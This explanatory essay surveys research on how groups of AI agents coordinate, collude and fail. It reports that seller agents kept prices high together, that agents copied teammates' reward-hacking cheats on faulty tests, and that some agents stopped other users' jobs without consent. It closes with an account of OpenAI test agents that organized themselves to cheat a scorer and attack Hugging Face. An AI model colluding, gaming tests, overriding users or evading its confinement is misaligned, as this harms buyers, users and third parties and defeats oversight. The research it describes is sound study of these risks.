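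How a company sets up its agents can matter as much as which model it chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally drives prices down to about cost. Buyers kept 15% of the available gains from trade when the agents chose a price every round after reading a full record of past prices, including their rivals'. That share rose to 95% when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and chose the probabilities of different prices for 25 or 50 rounds at a time. Further tests, in a market with differentiated products, suggested that the information mattered most. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the history each roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level.

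Sellers that keep prices high together can still be in conflict over who profits. When Lee put two Gemini agents in a market with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged about 1.85 and the DeepSeek agents about 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek agents considerably more profit. Bichler and colleagues saw the same pattern in single runs, where one agent held the highest allowed price and another earned 66% of the profit by usually matching that price and occasionally charging slightly less.

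Some of Lee's results count against treating sellers who charge the monopoly price as one agent that wants the largest total profit. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. A single agent that wanted profit would have cut its prices, but the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price in response to a new price cut only about a fifth of the time, so their high prices may owe more to inertia than to a threat of punishment. An experimenter could test this by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching whether the others punish it and later return to the high price, as Calvano's programs did.

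Collusion harms buyers equally whether or not the sellers' agents exchange messages, but the remedy may differ. Agents that coordinate through messages would be easier to disrupt. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Agents that only watch prices send no messages to intercept. Reading their reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because in another experiment the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its actions still kept prices above the competitive level. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough either. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which that instruction had no reliable effect, while an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion.

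## Measuring how far AI agents work as a unit

When several AI sellers all keep their prices high, an observer can't easily tell whether they are working as a unit or each just leaving its own price unchanged. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures how much information the agents' behavior carries jointly, instead of proposing a goal for the group and testing it.

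### A guessing game without communication

Riedl used a game that researchers had designed for people. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know the group's size. The only feedback after each round is whether the total was too high or too low.

The usual strategy for guessing games, which Riedl's instructions recommended, is to keep halving the remaining range. Suppose ten agents all do this when the target is 87. They say 25 (for a total of 250), then 12 (120), 6 (60), 9 (90), 7 (70) and 8 (80). Since 80 is too low and 90 is too high, they then alternate between the two totals and never win. They would win if seven of them said 9 and three said 8, but that requires them to act differently from one another. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into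 different roles.

### Information that only the whole carries

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The formula is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

where the sum covers every combination of values. If *X* and *Y* are independent, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and neither tells us anything about the other.

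Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a relationship that logicians call exclusive-or. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, we learn nothing about the light from looking at one switch, but we can tell whether it is on from looking at both. Each of the four combinations of switch positions has probability 1/4, and so does each combination together with the resulting state of the light. The light is on half the time, so the fraction is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 × 1/2) = 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The two switches together therefore carry one bit of information about the light.

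*Synergy* is information about an outcome that several parts carry together and none carries alone. Its opposite is redundancy, which is information that each part carries on its own. Two thermometers in the same room carry nearly the same information, so reading the second adds little. Partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into synergy, redundancy and the information unique to each source. Researchers calculate redundancy in several ways, and the choice affects how much synergy they find.

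Riedl applied this method to every pair of agents in a group. The outcome was the pair's guesses in the next round, and the synergy was what their current guesses revealed about it only in combination. Another measure covers the whole group:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t* (its total minus the target), and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess compared with an equal share of the target. Because the games are short, Riedl recorded each only as low or high. The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next one. The sum subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts that next error by itself. If *S* is positive, the group's current error carries information about its next error that the agents' guesses don't carry separately.

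A negative *S* doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. For example, the ten agents stuck between 8 and 9 move in perfect unison. Their error alternates between low and high, so the current error predicts the next one perfectly and the first term is one bit. Each agent's guess also predicts the next error perfectly, so the sum over agents is ten bits and *S* is 1 − 10 = −9.

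### Separating roles from parallel movement

In a short game, these measures can be positive by chance. Agents that receive the same feedback also tend to move together, even if they never consider one another. Riedl therefore compared each game with scrambled versions of itself.

One version swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. The totals stay the same, but any pattern of one agent always guessing high and another low disappears. A score that depended on stable roles should therefore fall. Swapping changes nothing for the ten agents in lockstep, because they all guessed the same number.

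Another version keeps each guess attached to its agent but cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and shuffles the blocks. This preserves the agents' habits but breaks up any longer sequence in which they adapted to one another. If a score holds up after the swapping but drops after the reordering, it probably reflects how the agents' guesses changed over time rather than which agent played which role.

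Neither version fully deals with the shared feedback, so Riedl also removed each agent's trend over the game and, in a stricter check, subtracted what a group of simple range-halving programs would have done.

### What the instructions changed

The main experiment used 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the control condition, agents received only the rules and the suggested strategy. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess, consider what roles those agents might be playing, and adjust to complement them.

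Giving the agents personas made them differ from one another more consistently, and instructing them to think about the others increased this further. Some agents used their personas in their reasoning, including one that cited its experience of corralling cattle as a reason to start near the middle. The particular mix of personas in a group made no detectable difference, so personas may have worked simply by giving identical agents a reason to differ.

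The instruction also made the groups more predictable. Riedl measured how much information the guesses of three agents jointly provided about the group's next error. This was clearly positive with the instruction and indistinguishable from zero in the other two conditions. But the three agents' guesses provided no more information than those of the most informative pair, which suggests that the agents were aligning with the same signal rather than combining in complicated ways.

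The evidence for synergy is harder to interpret. In all three conditions, *S* pooled across groups was higher than in the scrambled games. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, so we can't use the measure to tell whether a particular group is integrated. Synergy between pairs was significant in 37% of control groups, 44% of groups with personas and 18% of groups that also had the instruction. When Riedl recorded guesses as low, medium or high, only the groups with the instruction showed synergy under the stricter check, but they were also the only groups that didn't show it after the simpler correction for trends. We can probably conclude that the wording of the instructions changed how the agents coordinated, but not that it reliably increased their synergy.

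The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups that had more of both early in the game did somewhat better. Riedl suggests that a group needs redundancy to keep its members aimed at the same target and synergy to make their contributions fit together.

All five models that Riedl tested, including GPT-4.1 from April 2025, are far behind the current ones. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14% of its games in any condition. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, often got stuck because 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Some failed to realize that the other agents' guesses might have changed in the meantime. Stronger models might see the problem immediately, but they might also all respond to it in the same way.

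### Teams against single agents

*Collective intelligence* usually refers to performance. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a group achieving more than its best member could alone. Riedl's experiment didn't test whether groups did this, and a single agent controlling all ten guesses would have found the game easy.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. The table shows averages over all the tasks.

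| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| **Isolated agents whose outputs are joined** | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| **Agents who debate as equals** | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| **Agents under a coordinator** | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| **Coordinator plus messages between agents** | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The isolated agents did worst partly because nobody compared their outputs or took a vote. The other teams did about as well as one agent on average, but their results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinated team succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. One member could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a wall, an agent needs only to look up the recipe,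 move the materials and craft it. A team might split these steps among three agents and use up its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when the single agent already performed well. In their statistical model, leaving aside smaller terms, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when *P* is 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. This threshold correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle.

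The caution is justified because the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also point out that gains will seem to shrink as baselines rise even if teams help strong and weak agents equally. This happens because a team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent gets lucky and scores 55% instead of 45%, the baseline is 10 points higher and the team's measured gain is 10 points lower. This effect also makes the 15 correct predictions weaker evidence, since each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

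Yang and Shi avoided the problem by measuring ability on separate tasks, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether gains decline with ability. In about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations, they compared one agent with a team consisting of a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their checks, and tied in the other. In two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

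However, the coordinator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. A better-informed coordinator might have done better. Still, the experiment shows how easily dividing a job can separate the agent making a decision from the information it needs.

### When members know different things

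A team may outperform one agent simply because it does more work. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a team with as many independent agents as could run on the same number of tokens. It uses both the majority vote of those agents and a stricter standard, the chance that at least one of them is right. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly, the stricter standard is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 88% for six agents with *p* = 0.3. Even a perfect judge choosing among the independent agents' answers could not beat this standard, so a team that does must have produced something through interaction.

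When every agent saw the whole question, the established team methods that He and colleagues tested never beat a majority vote. On difficult science questions, four agents that debated did not reliably beat a single agent. The agents' messages mostly repeated what the other agents already knew, and confident agents could outvote the one that was right.

The results changed when the agents held different facts. He and colleagues gave four agents running Qwen3.8-27B a set of decisions in which the facts they all knew pointed to a wrong answer. Each agent also had private facts, and the team could find the right answer only by combining these facts.

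| How the team worked | Accuracy | Independent agents for the same tokens | Chance that at least one of those is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two rounds of debate** | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| **Each agent forwards its private facts** | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |
| **Agents organize themselves** | 68% | 21.3 | 80% |
| **Designers choose one agent to read everything** | 86% | 11.3 | 73% |

When agents forwarded facts, the team matched a single agent that had all the facts and the same budget, which scored 94%. Debate worked less well because agents passed on conclusions they had drawn from incomplete information, and other agents adopted them.

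In the last two rows, each agent could read only one message but could give its allowance to another agent. In about a third of the self-organized games, one agent became a hub, collecting enough allowances to read everything while the others waited for its answer. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. But the groups spent about two thirds of their tokens on negotiating and waiting, and independent agents using the same number of tokens would have been more likely to produce a right answer. None of the other five models that He and colleagues tried formed hubs in more than 5% of games.

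Dividing information can also make a task harder. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 models solve small mazes. In the collaborative version, two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both maps. Nearly all the models did significantly worse as a pair. In one conversation, an agent gave the row of a square before its column and its partner read the numbers the other way round, so they disagreed about where the walls were. Pairs of unequal models did better if the stronger one took the first few turns and established how to describe the maze.

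Being good at a task therefore seems to be a different skill from working on it well with others. He and colleagues found that training can improve both. They trained small agents on messages that the agents' own groups had produced and checked. The groups became more accurate, although in one version of the experiment the members were no better when they worked alone.

### Large groups

Adding more agents doesn't ensure that they will use each other's knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents, by posting problems from accounts that looked like ordinary members' accounts. Some problems were very hard exam questions, some required combining information from several contributors, and some only asked agents to count in sequence.

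The network did much worse on the exam questions than leading models did alone. Most posts received no reply, even when a reply only required giving the next number. When agents did engage with scattered information, they often combined it correctly. Their main problem was that they rarely read and answered one another, so the two million agents mostly acted separately. Agents with a shared assignment have more reason to respond, but they can still fail as their numbers grow. In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (2026), success at a joint sorting task dropped sharply in larger groups, whose members lost track of the shared state, used conflicting conventions or did not stop at the right time.

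Interaction was more useful in SwarmWorld, a simulated environment developed at MIT by Pal, Wang and Buehler. Envisioning, a technology research institute, reports in its summary *SwarmWorld* (2026) that hundreds of identical agents built devices there and learned mostly by looking at what others had already built. They gradually became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. The simulator then tested the devices under new disturbances, with the agents gone. Agents that shared a world produced a wider and more resilient range of technologies than agents that searched separately. But for finding the single best device, choosing the best result from many separate searches remained competitive.

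### Integration, performance and agency

These experiments measure three different things. Integration is how much the members' behaviors depend on one another or jointly carry information. Performance is how much the group achieves compared with what its members could achieve separately with the same resources. Agency is how well a single set of goals and beliefs predicts what the group does.

A group can perform well with no integration. If a hundred isolated agents answer a question and someone counts their votes, the winning answer may be better than any one agent's. The self-organized groups with hubs were much more integrated, but by He and colleagues' strictest standard they did worse than isolated agents would have.

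Synergy doesn't require a goal either. Two people who flip the staircase switches at random produce one bit of synergy about the light, even if they don't know of each other. Riedl likewise warns against inferring sophisticated thought from synergy, because it also arises in very simple systems.

The three measures can give different results for the same group, as the ten agents stuck between 8 and 9 show. They never win, so their performance is poor. Their synergy score is −9, and their only connection is the feedback they all hear. Yet the description "the group wants a total of 87" predicts their behavior quite well for several rounds, as the total falls from 250 to within 7 of the target. It would also predict how they respond if the target changed to 143. The description fails only at the end, when a single agent controlling all ten guesses would mix eights and nines to reach 87.

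An experimenter could look for this difference by changing the target halfway through a game or secretly adding 5 to one agent's guess in every round. A group that behaved as one agent would find the right total again, whatever its synergy score. Riedl's measures come from games without such disturbances, so they can show patterns in how the agents moved but not whether the group would have kept pursuing the target after one.

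## How AI agents behave differently in groups

A group of AI agents can agree completely even if its members never influence one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents could use any letter of the alphabet as a name, and whole populations settled on A. But the agents also overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, before they had interacted with one another. They shared this preference because they ran the same model, so isolated copies would have agreed as well.

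To show that a group changes its members, researchers need to compare them with agents that run the same model but don't interact. Even if interaction changes the members, it may only make them more alike, which can stop a group from acting as one agent.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared limited capacity and could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, all nine members saw the same number, while in others each member saw a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers and showed each to nine agents, so the two sets of prompts were identical and only the grouping differed. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6.00 with no number and 5.12 with a common number. The agents chose the most popular option about equally often in both numbered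 conditions. But a common number made members of the same group more likely to choose alike, whereas a single agent controlling all nine would have spread out their choices.

### Conventions

In the main experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters at the same time as its partner. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw a record of their last five meetings and were told to maximize their own points, but not that they belonged to a population. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

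Claude agents choosing among ten letters, which did not include A, had no measurable preference on their first turn, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. A simpler game with only Q and M shows how this can happen. Agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn and 48.7% on their second, both indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3% on their third. They responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, returned to M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it returned to Q only 45% of the time.

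A lone agent with no history is therefore an inadequate control, because a model can have a bias that appears only after certain experiences. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how four models responded to every possible history of up to five meetings, and used the results to simulate groups of different sizes. Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups that reached agreement chose the favored word 60% of the time with 3 members, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and always with 1,000. For another pair, Llama agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more favored the other.

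In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the incentive to agree. The study, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Half the agents started with each of two meaningless options, labelled k and z. A program then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward. The program kept swapping the labels at random, so a preference for one letter could not produce agreement.

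Nearly all the models followed the same rule. If *m* is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is about

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with probability 55%, which is less than its current 60% share, so the majority tends to shrink. If *β* is 2, the probability is 69% and the majority tends to grow. The dividing line is *β* = 1.

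Complete agreement requires a higher *β* in larger groups, because even agents that face a large majority sometimes choose the other option. With *β* = 2, a group of 50 will typically have about one dissenter, so it will soon reach a moment when everyone agrees. A group of 1,000 will have about twenty, and such a moment is extremely unlikely. The *β* needed for complete agreement is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, *β* also fell as the group grew. These two effects limited complete agreement to groups of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, and more capable ones generally followed the majority more closely.

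Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet align, and a magnet has no goal. These groups became more alike, but they gained nothing by agreeing because both options were equally good. The groups in the naming game come closer to being one agent, because a population with a convention earns as many points as a single agent controlling everyone would. The evidence would be stronger if the population switched together when another letter began to earn more points, but the experiment kept the rewards fixed.

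Following the majority can also prevent a group from acting on a preference that its members share. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. On one political question, groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved to the same side. When 90% of the agents started on the other side, almost all the groups stayed there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their minds could also move a group to that other side, and the group stayed there after they left. Shared training can't explain this result, because the agents' shared preference was for the opposite side. On the choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the preference was so strong that adding even 225 agents that never changed their minds had no lasting effect. A model's preference is therefore enough to predict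 what only some groups will do.

### Shared resources

When agents work for different people, they have to settle whose requests come first. The GovSim benchmark (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents could use a shared resource sustainably. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) point out that such tests score payoffs in a game, and that none imitates a situation in which each agent acts for a different person. They created 77 scenarios in which users share things such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They gave the same requests both to a team with one agent per user and to a single coordinator acting for everyone, so their results show how far the team falls short of the coordinator.

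In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight, on a shared budget that can't cover all the jobs. The agents can tell from the researchers' messages how much each job matters. The table shows the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible total.

| | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
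| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Teams with such interference usually achieved more in total, but they got closer to the best plan by overriding some of the people they were serving.

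Teams did much better with a common ranking of the jobs. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator. In another setting, where four users each wanted a software fix approved before a deadline, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. Opus 5 teams reached about 97% once every agent knew the order of priority, even without a leader. In terms of Harsanyi's theorem, the agents had lacked agreed weights for their users' goals.

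Other settings needed different remedies. When personal assistants placed a joint order, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always received one user's special request but often hadn't read it yet. Rerunning failed Opus 5 orders without changes satisfied the request 46% of the time, compared with 47% when only one agent could check out and 73% when the agent couldn't buy until it had read its messages. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but booked a later day to avoid moving someone's routine appointment. Stricter instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions.

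The members of each team ran the same model, so similarity alone did not make them act as one agent. Greater capability may not do so either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes experiments in which seven small, old language models competed for a limited resource. More sophisticated groups did better or worse depending on the capacity per agent.

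### Diffused responsibility

Agents that share a goal may still neglect it if each is responsible for only part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test included 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

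The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000, but they could not do both. That budget pays for treating 14 patients, at most half the cases. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445.

Single agents usually put more weight on catching sepsis than teams did. Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't infer how safely a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the team's results on another task.

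On the sepsis task, teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports the idea that responsibility was diffused, as when bystanders each leave it to someone else to call for help. The evidence is weaker on the news task, where these three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The AI model that labeled the transcripts was also given each program's results, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

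Several obvious remedies did not reliably help: having agents review the coders' work, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Review was unreliable even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat partly helped the two most capable models.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the range of single agents for every model. On the news task, it fell clearly short only for Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. Some of the failed remedies had also told agents to care about safety, so the lead probably helped because that agent could both see the whole system and change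 it.

Dividing the work made these teams less like one agent, because an agent that noticed a problem often treated it as someone else's job. Appointing a safety lead reverses this, but the group then depends on one member to act as a unit. If that member overlooks a danger, the other eight coders may again do nothing about it.

### The spread of cheating

Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. Under the rules, agents were not allowed to write code to fit a particular test and had to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per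 round it took part in.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put it in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

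These figures alone don't prove that agents copied one another. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if a problem makes cheating easy, agents are more likely both to see a teammate cheat and to cheat themselves. A third of the agents had also cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this early cheating not to being in a team but to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

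Experiments with planted records give better evidence of copying because the experimenter decides which agents see an example of cheating. The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

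An agent that sees a teammate's cheat learns both how to pass the test and that the system will accept the result, and both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Much of the effect may not be social, since 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat that appeared as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate.

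Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Each network included one agent planted to always cheat and 64 planted to always be honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this difference may come from the choice of problem, since all 3,055 submissions on one of the two problems followed the rule. On the other problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

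The timing of a warning also mattered. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

Copying made these agents more alike without giving them a common project. A team acting as one agent would have needed to find the faulty test only once, and could then have reported it for all its members. The habit of cheating also weakened when new agents took over, whereas a company's policies can survive a change of staff. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated, compared with the same 32%.

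### From simulated tasks to deployment

The experiments on conventions leave out most of what deployed agents do. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo told Öz (2026) that the study had found only a basic ingredient of cooperation and did not prove that agents could handle complex joint work. Some findings do seem to hold in richer settings. When Flint and colleagues let agents give short reasons for their choices, larger groups still developed stronger biases.

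The sepsis and programming tasks are closer to real work, but their designers made them impossible to complete as specified. They can show how agents respond when goals conflict or a test is wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A company's rates of cheating could be much lower if its tests are sound, or higher if faulty tests go unnoticed for months.

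Some failures may also depend on the software that connects the agents. The personal assistants might have honored more requests if their messages had arrived sooner. In the clinic, the software permanently retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which left some patients' calls unanswered. A company could measure the effect of grouping agents in its own system by randomly assigning similar tasks to single agents and to teams.

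Remedies are harder to transfer when nobody controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents governed by one organization, agents from several organizations that have agreed on rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. One organization can appoint a safety lead or remove a cheat from the shared record. Several organizations can do the same if they have agreed on who decides. On the open internet, an agent may have no way to find out who is responsible for the others or to make them follow a leader. Agents can also form groups that nobody planned, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026.

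## The OpenAI test agents that organized themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed this group or given it a goal. The most detailed account of how the group worked is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI; two of them work at METR, which tests AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

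OpenAI had started tens of thousands of separate agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board between July 8 and 13 to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack. Roughly 95% ran the same unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents acting separately, or several subagents that one agent had started.

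The three investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, so they delegated most of the analysis to other agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysts made errors that the investigators were sometimes slow to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which would make the group look more like a single agent than it was. They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled them, since the same model had taken part in the incident. The message counts are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motives.

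### Why their aims converged

Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a particular program and retrieve a secret code as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so OpenAI had unknowingly given many agents impossible tasks. These agents were working on different programs, but all of them could pass only by cheating, so a general method of cheating would help them all. One agent's success would also take nothing from another, so they had less reason to compete than the table carriers, who each gain by leaving the work to the other.

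Within hours, the agents could work out the correct codes. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each code. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

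This mistake helps show why ascribing beliefs to the group is useful for predicting its behavior. An observer who knew only how the scorer really worked would have expected the agents to submit their codes and stop. They continued, which an observer could have predicted by knowing that they wanted to pass and believed the scorer was stricter than it was.

### Roles and rules

The agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks. One called PHASEONE10841 started the board by asking for help. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived, and PHASEONE10841 sent it notes so that it could take over the research. This successor tended to delegate. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random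 and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor.

The successor nevertheless did not lead the attack. PHASEONE10841 had prompted the first steps toward it, other agents made the breakthroughs, and agents including JAN183411 and LILY divided up the work. As these coordinators became more active, the successor's share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11.

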